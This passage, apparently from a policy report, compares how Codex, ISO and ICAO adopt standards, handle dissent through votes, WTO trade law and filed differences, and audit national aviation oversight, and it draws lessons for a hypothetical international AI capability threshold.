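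She asked the members whether to vote on the limits. They first chose to decide this by secret ballot, by 64 to 54 with 6 abstentions, and then declined to proceed to a vote on the limits, by 68 to 59 with 9 abstentions (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012, *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*).

Ghana asked for a vote again in 2012. This time the EU requested a secret ballot, the procedure its observer had condemned in 1995. The Commission agreed to this by 92 votes to 41, decided by 68 to 64 to vote on adoption, and adopted the limits by 69 to 67. If one supporter had voted the other way, the result would have been a tie. Because the ballot was secret, the count does not show how each government voted.

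When the Codex Alimentarius Commission met in November 2022, supporters of residue limits for zilpaterol, then at Step 4, tried to save a year by having them adopted at Steps 5 and 8 in one decision. Codex often does this for uncontroversial residue limits. *Conduct of discussions at CAC45* (2022), a letter from the Commission's chair, Steve Wearne, explained that this shortcut combines three decisions: to adopt at Step 5, to skip Steps 6 and 7, and to adopt at Step 8. The first and third need only a simple majority. Wearne required a two-thirds majority for the second because the responsible committee had not recommended skipping those steps, so skipping them meant setting aside the normal procedure.

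The supporters won the Step 5 vote with 87 votes. Agri-Pulse's *US gets partial victory in vet drug battle with EU, China* reports that they needed 87 again to skip the middle steps and got 84. China, Russia, India, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey joined the EU in opposition, while the United Kingdom, South Korea and Qatar abstained. The limits went to Step 6 for another round of comments, although the chair of the residues committee said the committee had no technical work left to do on them, according to the Codex news item reproduced by the University of Reading (2022).

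By the next session, the limits could be adopted without skipping any steps. Leprêtre (2024), a food standards specialist, reports that Wearne had consulted nearly 90 members in the meantime without finding a consensus. The United Kingdom made a late proposal, supported by China, for a footnote stating that countries should trade in meat produced with zilpaterol only by mutual agreement. Other delegations objected that trade already depends on agreement between the two sides, or that a footnote would create a "second class" of standards, and the FAO and WHO legal offices generally advised against such footnotes. The Commission then voted by 86 to 51 to advance the limits to Step 8 and by 88 to 49 to adopt them, with 11 abstentions each time.

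The shares below leave out abstentions, as Codex does.

| Year | Text adopted | For | Against | Share in favour | Votes needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Five growth hormones | 33 | 29 | 53.2% | 42 |
| 1997 | Inspection guidelines | 46 | 16 | 74.2% | 42 |
| 2012 | Ractopamine | 69 | 67 | 50.7% | 91 |
| 2023 | Zilpaterol | 88 | 49 | 64.2% | 92 |

A two-thirds rule would have blocked all three decisions on growth promoters. Zilpaterol would have failed by only four votes, and might have passed if a few more of its opponents had abstained. The inspection guidelines would have passed despite the American objection.

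### Whether a vote is a failure

China's delegation called the 2023 adoption "the second time we witnessed the failure of Codex" and said voting had undermined the principle of consensus, according to Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter*. In 1995, by contrast, China had voted against delaying a decision on the hormones. Russia said it deeply regretted the lack of consensus.

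The United States was on the winning side in both recent disputes, but after the ractopamine vote USDA reported the American position that adopting standards by vote "should be a rare exception" to consensus. Votes are rare in practice, and Codex adopts dozens of standards a year without one. In 2023 the Commission adopted all the other texts its committees had sent it for final approval.

China made the best case for consensus in 2011, while arguing against the ractopamine limits. Its delegation pointed out that China and the EU produced 70 percent of the world's pork and ate more than 70 percent of it, so a pork standard that both rejected would lack credibility. A one-state, one-vote rule gives no weight to these shares of production and consumption. After losing the vote in 2012, the European Commission made the general point that standards that are to apply universally "also need to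 be universally accepted".

The objection to consensus is that it gives a few members a veto. In the 1999 debate, some delegations warned that requiring complete agreement would prevent progress, and said members should look for acceptable compromises in a reasonable time. A government that dislikes a standard has little reason to compromise if it can block the standard by refusing to agree. Animal drug makers had an obvious interest in that argument, and their trade association welcomed the 2012 vote. But smaller countries also made the argument. In written comments on zilpaterol, Ghana said that national regulators needed an international reference because countries were already trading in meat from treated cattle.

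By 2023 the case for ending the zilpaterol debate was strong. Leprêtre reports almost unanimous agreement that JECFA's assessment was sound, although Thailand and others wanted it to cover more of the organs their people eat. No new data had arrived. In *Maximum residue limits for zilpaterol adopted by Codex Alimentarius Commission*, Jukes (2023) quotes Wearne as perceiving "a sense of impatience" among members after more than a decade of discussion. More time was unlikely to produce agreement, because the remaining dispute was over whether farmers should use growth promoters at all.

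Decisions made without a vote can also override a large minority. In 2022 the Commission set limits for aflatoxins, which are toxins from mould, in food for infants and young children: 15 parts per billion in food aid and 10 in commercial products. Leprêtre (2022) reports that almost all African countries objected to the higher limit for food aid, and that more than 50 countries recorded reservations. The Commission adopted both limits anyway, without a vote. JECFA's secretariat considered both levels protective, and the higher one was meant to keep food aid affordable. The dissenters were at least as numerous as the 49 members who voted against zilpaterol a year later, yet nobody called the aflatoxin decision a failure of consensus. Whether a chair finds a consensus seems to depend partly on who is objecting and how strongly they are prepared to resist.

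### Office Open XML at ISO

ISO's stricter rule did not prevent a bitter dispute in 2007 and 2008 over Office Open XML, Microsoft's file format for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Some governments had begun to prefer open standards for their documents, and in 2006 ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), had approved a rival format, OpenDocument. Microsoft risked losing government customers if its own format was not approved too.

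Ecma International, an industry standards association in Geneva, adopted Microsoft's format and submitted it to ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology. Ecma used a fast-track procedure that sends an existing standard straight to a ballot of national bodies. Those bodies had five months to examine about 6,000 pages.

As the deadline approached, about eleven national bodies upgraded to P-members of the joint committee, which raised the total from around 30 to 41. Most of them voted for the format. ISO's rules allowed this, but critics suspected that they had joined just for this ballot. Similar newcomers joined the subcommittee on document formats, where later ballots failed because too few of its enlarged membership took part. In Sweden, Microsoft acknowledged that an employee had offered business partners marketing support if they joined the national committee and voted yes.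 The Swedish standards institute annulled its vote, citing evidence that one participant had voted more than once, and Sweden took no position in the first ballot.

That ballot closed in September 2007, and the format failed both tests. ISO announced that 17 of the 32 P-member votes (53 percent) were in favour, well below the required two-thirds, and that 18 of all 69 votes (26 percent) were against, just above the permitted quarter.

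National bodies had sent thousands of comments with their votes. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to deal with roughly a thousand proposed responses, and they settled most of them together, without discussing each one. Each national body then had 30 days to change its vote. Enough switched for the format to pass, with 75 percent of P-members' votes in favour (24 of 32) and 14 percent of all votes against (10 of 71). The American standards body voted yes in both rounds, and the Chinese body voted no in both.

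Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, mainly over the procedure, including the use of the fast track for such a long text and the lack of time for discussion in Geneva. The management boards of ISO and IEC rejected the appeals in August 2008, and the standard came out that November.

The second test worked as intended in the first round, because it forced Microsoft and Ecma to answer technical objections. But neither test takes into account why a country has joined a committee or whether its experts have had time to read the draft. And despite the large majority, the losing countries did not all accept the result. Four big developing countries and China, which together had over a third of the world's population, voted no in the final round, but ISO counted them as five votes out of 71.

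### One AI ballot under three rules

Suppose a future AI standards body has 140 member countries. It proposes a capability threshold requiring developers to secure any model that outperforms practising virologists on an agreed test. Eighty members vote for the threshold, 50 vote against and 10 abstain.

Codex would adopt a standard that received 80 of 130 votes, or 61.5 percent, not counting abstentions. Under a two-thirds rule, the standard would need 87 votes and would fail.

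ISO would reject the threshold too, however the P-members voted, because 50 votes against out of 130 is 38.5 percent, above the permitted quarter. Supporters would have to persuade 18 opponents to vote yes, which would reduce the opposition to 32 of 130, or 24.6 percent. If they could only persuade opponents to abstain, they would need 24 of them, because each abstention also reduces the number of votes counted.

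This count can't be used to predict what ICAO would do, because its Council votes on standards, not its full membership. If a Council of 36 split in the same proportions, about 21 states would vote yes, three short of the 24 needed to adopt the threshold. But Council members are chosen partly for their importance in the field, and they might favour the threshold more than the membership as a whole. If 24 of them voted yes, the threshold would go to all 140 countries and take effect unless 71 registered their disapproval. The 50 opponents could not stop it, even if the 10 undecided countries joined them. Countries would therefore compete over who sits on the Council, and for AI they would have to decide which countries are of chief importance in the field.

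All three rules also give the same result whether the 50 opponents are countries with no frontier developers or include both the United States and China.

### After a narrow vote

The EU kept its ban after each defeat. In October 1995 a British minister told Parliament that the new Codex hormone limits were not binding and that the European ban still applied, including to imported meat (Hansard, 1995). After the 2012 vote a European Commission spokesman said the EU would keep refusing meat from countries that used ractopamine (eFeedLink, *EU against international limit on ractopamine*, 2012). In 2023 the EU again said it would not accept meat from treated animals, though the zilpaterol limits had passed by 39 votes, compared with two for ractopamine.

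The narrow margins do not explain these refusals, because the EU's ban was older than the votes and the EU responded in much the same way to losing by 39 as to losing by two. The small margin in 2012 gave the losers an extra argument, though. The Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), a draft of the ministers' conclusions, states that adoption by a slim majority "undermines the credibility and universal acceptance of the standards". It asks for stronger checks that exporters keep meat for Europe free of ractopamine, and some delegations wanted Codex to require a large majority in future. The vote seems to have made European governments more determined to enforce their ban.

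Countries without a fixed position had more use for the standard. Alemanno and Capodieci note that about six weeks after the ractopamine vote, Taiwan gave notice that it would set permitted levels for the drug in imported beef. The timing suggests that the Codex limits helped, although Taiwan was also under American pressure to open its market. In the zilpaterol debate, several developing countries that did not allow the drug at home still wanted a Codex limit to check imported meat against.

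Large buyers could ignore the result and make exporters adapt. China lost the vote to the United States but kept its ban on ractopamine. Seven years later, in 2019, the meat companies Tyson Foods and JBS USA told their American pig suppliers to stop using the drug so that the companies could sell pork to China.

An outvoted government can protect its consumers from ractopamine at its own border, and its refusal does little harm to people elsewhere. A government that refused an AI threshold would leave other countries exposed, because people can use models built abroad. If a majority adopted a threshold over the objection of China or the United States, developers in that country could go on releasing models above it, so the vote would not limit the most capable models in the world. The states that accepted the threshold could still use it to decide which models their companies and public services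 may buy, and some foreign developers would comply if those markets were large enough, as the pork producers did.

A higher majority would not solve this. In a body of 190 countries, 127 could meet a two-thirds rule with both the United States and China opposed. Only a rule requiring the agreement of every state where frontier developers are based would prevent this, and it would let each of those states block any threshold indefinitely. Voting is more useful for matters on which losing would do a reluctant power little harm, such as the format of a test report. If the United States or China lost a vote on the threshold itself, the other states would still have to negotiate with it.

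## How voluntary standards gain legal force, and how states opt out

Codex limits were once only advice, and a government could ignore any it disliked. This became riskier on 1 January 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) was established with two agreements that tie national rules to international standards. A country can still set a stricter rule than Codex or ISO recommends, but if the rule keeps out foreign goods, an exporting country can challenge it before a WTO panel. A government that loses and won't change its rule may face trade sanctions. ICAO instead lets a state depart from a standard if it tells ICAO how its own rules differ.

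### The two trade agreements

The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (the SPS agreement) covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and dangerous substances in food. It makes Codex the reference for food safety. If a country copies a Codex standard in full, WTO law presumes that its rule is lawful unless a challenger proves otherwise. A country that adopts only part of the standard doesn't get this presumption, but the challenger still has to make the case against its rule. A country may aim for more protection than the standard provides if a scientific risk assessment supports its rule. Writing all the Codex ractopamine limits into law therefore carries little legal risk, while a ban on the drug needs a risk assessment to support it.

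The SPS Agreement lets governments adopt a provisional measure when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but they must then look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (the TBT agreement) covers most other mandatory rules about products, including labels, and gives ISO standards much of their legal weight. Governments must use relevant international standards as a basis for their rules unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim. If a rule follows such a standard and serves an aim listed in the agreement, such as health, safety or national security, WTO judges presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade. The agreement does not list approved standards bodies, so WTO judges have had to decide which bodies qualify.

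### Hormones: a stricter rule needs a risk assessment

The EU banned growth hormones in cattle in the 1980s, before the WTO existed. After Codex narrowly adopted limits for five of them in July 1995, the United States requested a WTO panel in April 1996. Canada brought a parallel case. The panel held that a rule "based on" a Codex standard had to conform to it, a reading that would have made Codex limits nearly compulsory.

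The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals against panel rulings, rejected that reading in January 1998. It reasoned that Codex texts were recommendations and that governments would not have made them binding without saying so clearly. It also held that a country's right to choose its own level of protection was a right in itself, not an exception to a general duty to follow Codex. A challenger therefore has to make the initial case against a stricter rule.

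But the country must have a risk assessment that reasonably supports the rule. The Appellate Body was fairly generous about what counts as one. The assessment can come from another country or an international organisation. It does not have to show that the risk exceeds some minimum size, and it can rest on the views of a minority of qualified scientists, especially when lives are at stake. It can also cover the risk that farmers will misuse a drug, because the relevant risk is the one "in the real world where people live and work and die". The panel had relied on a sharp division between risk assessment and risk management, much like the one Codex uses, but the Appellate Body pointed out that the SPS agreement never mentions risk management.

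The EU still lost, because its studies dealt with the cancer risk of hormones in general rather than the small residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert, George Lucier, had estimated the risk from the added oestrogen at up to one in a million, but the Appellate Body did not think his opinion was enough without studies of those residues. The EU had no risk assessment at all for a sixth hormone, which had no Codex limit.

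The EU still kept the ban. In 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to impose sanctions worth about $117 million a year, and Canada to impose sanctions worth about C$11 million a year. The EU commissioned new studies and in 2003 reissued the ban, permanently for one hormone and provisionally for the other five. *United States* (2008), a WTO Appellate Body report on the American sanctions, left open whether the new ban was lawful. In a 2009 settlement, the EU agreed to import more beef from untreated cattle and the United States agreed to phase out its sanctions.

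The WTO Appellate Body explicitly protected the right of national regulators to set stricter standards than Codex does, and the EU's ban survived. Pereira therefore goes too far in arguing that WTO rulings make stricter protection "virtually impossible", though the argument is stronger for countries that cannot afford a long dispute. Smythe (2013), in *What's the Beef with Food standards?*, notes that sanctions could be especially damaging for small economies that depend on exports, so the threat of a case gives them a strong incentive to adopt Codex limits. Unlike the EU, which could afford to keep its ban, a small beef exporter might have given way before anyone filed a complaint.

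### Sardines: a standard does not need consensus

An EU regulation allowed companies to sell only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, as preserved sardines. Peru exported a different fish, *Sardinops sagax*, and wanted to sell it as "Peruvian sardines". A Codex standard allowed sellers to use the name "sardines" for this and other sardine-like species if they added a qualifier such as the country of origin. Peru challenged the EU regulation under the TBT agreement.

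The EU argued that only standards adopted by consensus count under the TBT agreement, but the WTO Appellate Body disagreed in 2002. ISO and its electrical counterpart include consensus in their definition of a standard. The negotiators of the TBT agreement had left the word out of theirs and added a note that the agreement covers documents "not based on consensus". The Appellate Body concluded that the omission was deliberate. It did not have to apply this reasoning to a standard that had passed by a narrow vote, because nobody had shown that the sardine standard lacked consensus. It added that standards bodies could still require consensus under their own rules.

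The remaining question was whether the EU had used the Codex standard as a basis for its regulation. It had copied the part about *Sardina pilchardus* and ignored the part about other species. The Appellate Body held that a standard cannot be the basis for a rule that contradicts it, and that a government cannot use only the relevant parts it likes. The EU also argued that the Codex standard was inappropriate because European consumers understood "sardines" to mean only the European fish, but the evidence did not establish that they did. The EU changed its labelling rule in 2003. It had resisted for years in the hormones dispute, and probably complied quickly here because its voters cared much less about how tinned fish was labelled.

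The sardines ruling concerned the TBT agreement, but the SPS agreement does not require consensus either. The ractopamine limits, which passed by two votes, therefore have the same legal standing as a limit that every country supported. This means a government that is narrowly outvoted in Codex also loses some legal protection.

### Tuna: the standards body must be open

The United States allowed tuna to be labeled "dolphin-safe" only if boats had not surrounded dolphins with nets to catch it. Mexico's fleet fished this way under a regional agreement that certified a catch if observers saw no dolphins killed or seriously injured. Mexico complained that the American rule should have followed the regional standard, so the WTO's Appellate Body had to decide whether that standard was international.

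It drew on a decision from 2000 by the TBT Committee, in which all WTO members sit. WTO (2017) reprints the decision, which sets out six principles for international standards:

| Principle | What a standards body should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Announce new work early, allow time for written comments and publish the result promptly |
| Openness | Admit the relevant bodies of all WTO members without discrimination, at every stage of the work |
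| Impartiality and consensus | Avoid favouring any supplier, country or region, and try to reconcile conflicting arguments |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Respond to regulatory needs and new science, and review standards that have become obsolete |
| Coherence | Avoid duplicating or contradicting the work of other international bodies |
| Development dimension | Find practical ways for developing countries to take part, including technical assistance |

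The dolphin agreement did not meet the openness requirement because, by then, a country could join only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite it. Mexico called the invitation a formality but did not persuade the Appellate Body, which ruled in 2012 that the agreement was not an international standards body. The United States still lost the case because its label discriminated against Mexican tuna.

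*Tuna* (2012), a legal commentary on the ruling, observes that the Appellate Body was lenient about a standard-setting body's form but strict about its quality. The body need not be a formal organisation, and it can qualify even if it has adopted only one standard and mainly does other things. But judges will check whether governments recognise its work on standards and whether it follows the six principles. Together with the sardines ruling, this means a body can probably adopt a standard by vote if it is open to all and has a serious procedure for seeking consensus first.

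### Whether legal force made Codex more political

Several researchers argue that the 1995 agreements made Codex more political. A Codex limit could now help decide a trade dispute, so governments and companies had more reason to fight over its content. Klotz (2018) reports in *The Nexus between the World Trade Organization and Codex Alimentarius* that the older research, which relies on interviews and selected committee reports, found that consensus became harder to reach and that countries tried harder to make Codex standards match their existing rules.

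Klotz tested part of this claim by counting the people listed in more than 850 reports of Codex meetings between 1963 and 2015. The annual averages rose sharply:

| Average per year | Before 1995 | After 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| States taking part | 74 | 144 |
| Non-governmental organisations taking part | 37 | 76 |
| Delegates from states | 974 | 2,449 |
| Delegates from non-governmental organisations | 103 | 366 |

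Most of the non-governmental organisations are in effect industry associations. One group of pesticide makers sent an average of ten delegates to the committee on pesticide residues, more than any state did.

These figures show that Codex became busier, but not necessarily more political. They compare an average over three decades with an average over two, so any steady growth would produce a gap. Klotz describes the analysis as preliminary and does not claim to have isolated the effect of the WTO. Attendance at some committees was already rising during the trade negotiations that began in 1986, perhaps because governments expected the new agreements. The average number of delegates per participating state rose only from about 13 to 17, so most of the increase came from more countries taking part. This may have made Codex more legitimate, even if it also changed the tone of the meetings.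 Klotz expected powerful exporters to become more dominant, but his measure of how much the network centred on a few participants stayed fairly stable.

The best evidence for the claim is in particular disputes. The United States cited the hormone limits in a WTO case less than a year after Codex adopted them. The new link to trade disputes also prompted the failed attempt to require a two-thirds majority in Codex. But the EU and the United States had been arguing about hormones since the 1980s, so trade law intensified an existing conflict. The link to trade law probably had little effect on the many standards nobody wanted to challenge.

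### How ICAO handles dissent

Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a state that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard, or considers a different rule necessary, must immediately notify ICAO of the difference between its own practice and the standard. If ICAO amends a standard and the state does not change its rules to match, it has 60 days from the adoption of the amendment to give notice or explain what it plans to do. ICAO then informs all the other states.

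A state can file a difference from an ICAO standard without proving that its own rule is safer or producing a risk assessment. It can even file one because it cannot afford to comply. The United States, for example, has filed differences for its weather reports for pilots, which give visibility in statute miles and air pressure in inches of mercury instead of ICAO's standard metric units. It publishes these differences with many others, so foreign airlines can prepare their crews, who can work safely with either set of units if they know which one they will hear.

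States often file notices of where their rules differ from ICAO's, even when they have strong aviation regulators, but these filings are far from complete. ICAO's annexes contain more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices. A full record of all 193 members' positions on each one would have more than 2.3 million entries, and every amendment could make some of them out of date. A small aviation authority may not have enough lawyers and engineers to compare its rules with the annexes. ICAO's auditors have repeatedly found states that depart from a standard without reporting it.

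The number of filed differences is therefore a poor measure of compliance. A state with no filings might meet every standard or might never have checked, and one with hundreds might be among the most careful. Unreported differences are more dangerous than reported ones, because other countries' pilots and regulators will assume the standard applies.

Article 38 makes it easier for governments that disagree with a standard to stay in ICAO. A government that loses a vote in the Council can opt out of that standard while accepting the rest, and it keeps its right to take part in revising it later. It therefore has less reason to block a text or leave the organisation. The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to ICAO during the last two decades of the Cold War.

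Opting out has limits. Other states have to recognise a country's certificates for aircraft and crew only if its requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards, so its airlines can lose access to foreign airports if the difference is serious. No state can opt out of ICAO's rules of the air over the high seas. Aircraft from many countries share that airspace and no government controls it, so one state's exception could put other countries' passengers at risk.

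### What this means for an AI threshold

Trade law probably would not give an AI capability threshold much force. The SPS agreement almost certainly does not apply, because it deals with hazards in food and with pests and diseases spread by animals, plants and goods, not with models that could help someone make a virus. The TBT agreement covers products but not services. A model built into a medical device might count as part of a product, but most people use frontier models over the internet, which looks more like a service. Downloadable models are harder to classify, and WTO members have argued for years about how to treat digital deliveries.

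Even if a model counted as a product, the TBT agreement would apply only to rules about its characteristics or how the developer produced it. A duty to protect the model's files from theft might not qualify. The agreement also excludes the specifications governments set for their own purchases, so a government could refuse to buy models above a threshold without having to defend that choice under the agreement. The WTO's separate agreement on services also refers to international standards, but the obligation is weaker and depends on which sectors a country has agreed to open.

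Trade law also mainly constrains rules that are too strict. A beef exporter complains when another country bans its meat, but no exporter loses sales because a foreign government is too lax with its own companies. If the TBT agreement applied, it could help a country defend a ban on imported models that exceeded an agreed threshold, but it would not make the United States or China restrict what their own developers build. Enforcement has also weakened since the hormones case. The United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which from December 2019 had too few members to hear new appeals, so a losing government could stall a case by appealing.

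A threshold would get even this limited support only if the body that adopted it counted as international under WTO rules. The TBT agreement defines an international body as one open to the relevant bodies of at least all 166 WTO members. A body open to only some of them is regional, regardless of geography. The services agreement has a similar test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the evaluation network) brings together government AI testing bodies from ten members, not including China. If those members choose whom to admit, the network would probably fail the test for the same reason as the dolphin agreement.

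The network could open its membership, but its members might then share less about dangerous capabilities and the weaknesses of their tests. Alternatively, it could develop a test method and take it to ISO, which is open to national standards bodies from every country. ISO would suit a method better than a threshold, since its members could check a method without seeing the most sensitive results. Under the TBT Committee's decision, the six principles should also apply when an international body delegates technical work, so ISO could not simply approve a text that ten governments had written in private. Without a qualifying standard, a country could still restrict dangerous models on health or national security grounds, but it would lose the presumption in its favour.

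The hormones dispute is a good reason to agree on AI thresholds before attaching penalties to them. If crossing a threshold immediately led to sanctions or a ban, each government would judge a proposed test by what it would do to its own companies. Evaluators would also be reluctant to admit that a test was flawed, because doing so could overturn a penalty. During a period without penalties, evaluators could compare results and correct the test. Governments could report where their practices differ from the standard, as they do at ICAO, so that other countries would know which results they could rely on. A state might report, for example, that it uses a different elicitation method or lets developers release a model before the evaluation is complete.

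A threshold without penalties may not restrain anyone. A developer could cross it, and its government could do no more than file a difference. This is a serious problem for AI because, as with aircraft over the high seas, the danger would extend beyond the state that opted out. Notified differences therefore suit test methods and timetables better than the most dangerous capabilities. For those capabilities, the states with frontier developers would eventually need a commitment without an opt-out, which would be easier to negotiate once they trusted the test.

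The rise in attendance at Codex before 1995 suggests that governments may start competing over a voluntary standard as soon as they expect it to become binding. Their concern was justified, because the WTO agreements gave new legal weight to existing standards. When Codex approved its sardine standard in 1978, nobody could have known that Peru would use it to overturn an EU regulation. An AI agreement could reduce the fear of such changes by stating from the start that no existing threshold will carry penalties unless the participating states separately decide that it should.

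## How aviation audits national safety oversight and helps weaker states

ICAO lets a state opt out of a standard by reporting a difference, but for half a century it had no regular way to check whether the states that reported nothing were complying. Since 1999 it has sent auditors to examine whether governments can supervise the airlines, airports and pilots under their authority. The auditors don't inspect the airlines themselves. ICAO publishes each state's result as a percentage. It has audited 187 of its 193 members, including China and the United States in 2024.

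### Fifty years without inspection

The Chicago Convention leaves oversight to each state. A government licenses its own pilots and certifies its own airlines, and other states rely on those licenses and certificates when the airlines land at their airports. The drafters did not provide for anyone to check the government's work. *Legitimacy of the International Civil Aviation Organization's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* (Detra, 2006) describes ICAO's move into regulation as "unforeseen" by the Convention but concludes that the audits are legitimate.

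The United States acted first, after a foreign airliner crashed in New York at the start of the 1990s. Inspectors from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made trial visits to 12 countries whose airlines wanted to fly to the United States. The FAA says their findings led it to set up a permanent programme in August 1992. The programme assesses foreign regulators, not individual airlines, against ICAO's standards. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2022), two-thirds of the regulators in the first assessments had deficiencies.

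The FAA began publishing its ratings in 1994 and now uses two categories. Airlines from a Category 1 country may apply to open routes to the United States, or to carry passengers booked by an American airline under that airline's flight number. Airlines from a Category 2 country can usually keep their existing American routes but cannot add new ones. A single serious gap, such as missing laws, is enough for a Category 2 rating under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*.

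This put ICAO in an awkward position, because one member was grading the others on ICAO's own standards. In 1995 it started a voluntary, donation-funded programme covering only pilot licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* reports that 67 assessments in two years confirmed a worldwide problem. The heads of national aviation authorities called for compulsory audits in 1997, and the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme began on 1 January 1999. The timing suggests the American assessments pushed ICAO to act, although its own findings gave it sufficient reason to do so.

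ICAO designed the programme so that no state could complain of being singled out. It funded the programme from its regular budget instead of donations, applied the same criteria to every state, and required each to sign the same memorandum of understanding without changes.

### What the auditors check

The audit covers the eight critical elements of a working oversight system. The scores below are averages for the 159 states in ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

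| Critical element | What a state needs | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aviation law | A statute that gives inspectors access to aircraft, staff and records | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules that match ICAO's standards | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. State system | An authority with clear duties, enough staff and enough money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Qualified staff | Minimum qualifications and regular training for inspectors | 48.5 | 63.2 |
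| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, procedures and equipment | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Licensing | Checks before a person or company may operate | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspections after that | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | A process that gets problems fixed in time, by force if necessary | 55.1 | 57.1 |

The first five elements concern what a state has set up, and the last three concern what it does with it.

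Auditors test the elements with a standard list of protocol questions. The edition in use from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions in eight areas, including airworthiness, air traffic services and accident investigation. One question might be whether the authority plans its inspections of airlines, and the auditor would then want to see the plan and the inspectors' reports.

ICAO chooses which states to visit based on earlier results, air traffic volume and progress on known problems. It announces each year's schedule the previous June. The state describes its aviation sector in a questionnaire and collects evidence for each question. In its training material, ICAO suggests that states hold a mock audit first. Most auditors are specialists whom governments lend to ICAO. According to an ICAO working paper (2025), the roster had 114 qualified people by the end of 2024, and both China and the United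 States were lending staff on long secondments.

The burden of proof is on the state. If the auditors can't obtain enough evidence that it complies, they issue a finding and mark the question "not satisfactory". The state answers with a corrective action plan, but the finding stays open until the state has fixed every deficiency it describes and ICAO has verified the evidence. ICAO can check a new law or manual from its headquarters in Montreal, but it sends a team on a "validation mission" to check that inspectors are carrying out inspections.

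Some problems are too urgent for this process. ICAO declares a significant safety concern when a state lets an airline or other operator keep working despite failing to meet minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO sends the technical details to all member states, which can then restrict flights. At the end of 2024, nine concerns remained open in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

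### Working out a score

The effective implementation score is the share of applicable questions that a state answers satisfactorily:

Effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A hypothetical island state builds no aircraft, so 140 of the 790 questions do not apply to it. Auditors find 429 of the other 650 satisfactory, a score of 66 percent. Over the next two years the government passes a new aviation act and writes the missing manuals, and ICAO closes 52 findings.

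| | Applicable questions | Satisfactory at the audit | Satisfactory two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements 1–5 (set up) | 400 | 300 (75.0%) | 352 (88.0%) |
| Elements 6–8 (carried out) | 250 | 129 (51.6%) | 129 (51.6%) |
| All | 650 | 429 (66.0%) | 481 (74.0%) |

The score has gone up by eight points, even though the authority's inspectors may not have visited any more aircraft. Every question counts equally, so a missing form lowers the score as much as a missing inspection. ICAO recognises the problem and calculates two further scores, one for elements 6 to 8 alone and one for the questions that bear most directly on flight safety.

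The invented state is fairly realistic. ICAO reported in July 2026 that the worldwide average had reached 69 percent in 2025, and that the greatest weaknesses were still in fixing known problems, employing enough qualified staff and carrying out inspections. Over the previous decade, the average for qualified staff rose by almost 15 points, while the average for fixing problems rose by two.

The regional averages for 2024 show the same gap between law and practice.

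| Region | Aviation law (%) | Surveillance (%) | Resolution of safety issues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 84.5 | 76.8 | 70.5 |
| Asia and Pacific | 69.0 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| Eastern and southern Africa | 73.5 | 46.4 | 37.6 |
| Western and central Africa | 82.6 | 48.5 | 35.7 |

Western and central African states have aviation laws almost as complete as Europe's, but they score half as high as European states on getting problems fixed. A parliament can copy a model law in one session, but building an inspectorate takes years and money for salaries, and airlines can often hire away the best inspectors.

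Progress is also less steady than the rising average suggests. ICAO compared successive audits of the same states between 2014 and 2024 and found that scores rose in 50 cases, by about 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by about 15. ICAO interprets this as a tendency to improve. But according to its working paper, from 2022 to 2024 alone, 25 scores rose by an average of 11.2 points and 17 fell by an average of 17.0, so the total gains and losses almost exactly cancelled out.

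Part of the explanation may be that validation missions recheck questions a state has already failed, so they nearly always raise its score. A full audit also rechecks the questions the state passed. A high score after a validation mission is therefore weaker evidence than the same score after a full audit.

### Publishing the results

At first, under ICAO's voluntary programme, only the assessed state saw its results. From 1999 every member state received a summary. When ICAO widened the audits in the mid-2000s, it opened the full reports to all members and put summaries on a public website. States could choose to release more, but Rosenkrans (2008) found in *Going Public Again* that most had released only a one-page chart. Anyone can now use ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* to look up a country's score in each category and compare it with other countries' scores.

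ICAO believes that openness makes states fix problems faster. The best evidence comes from its separate audits of aviation security, which cover matters such as passenger screening. Between 2022 and 2024, states dealt with 17 preliminary security concerns before ICAO posted them on a secure portal. Some states would probably have acted anyway, but the prospect of posting gave them a deadline. The portal is not public, so exposure to other governments can apparently be enough to make states act.

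Because the scores are public, governments can also boast about them. The Oman Observer's *Oman ranked 5th globally for implementing air safety measures* reports that the country's score rose to 95.95 percent from 60.47 percent in 2020, when it ranked 133rd. Fiji's aviation authority announced in January 2026 that Fiji's score of 76.25 percent ranked 11th among the 37 countries in its region, according to FBC News' *Fiji tops global aviation safety* (2026). An aviation minister can use a ranking like this to argue for inspector funding, even to a finance minister who knows nothing about airworthiness.

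Governments may prepare for the audit while neglecting safety oversight itself. They can also postpone the audit. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 20 safety audit activities and seven postponements in 2025. ICAO shares the reasons for postponements only with member states, so outsiders can't tell whether a government had a real emergency or feared a low score. Under its current audit manual, ICAO can respond to a postponement with a mandatory request for information and, if the response is unsatisfactory, issue a significant safety concern.

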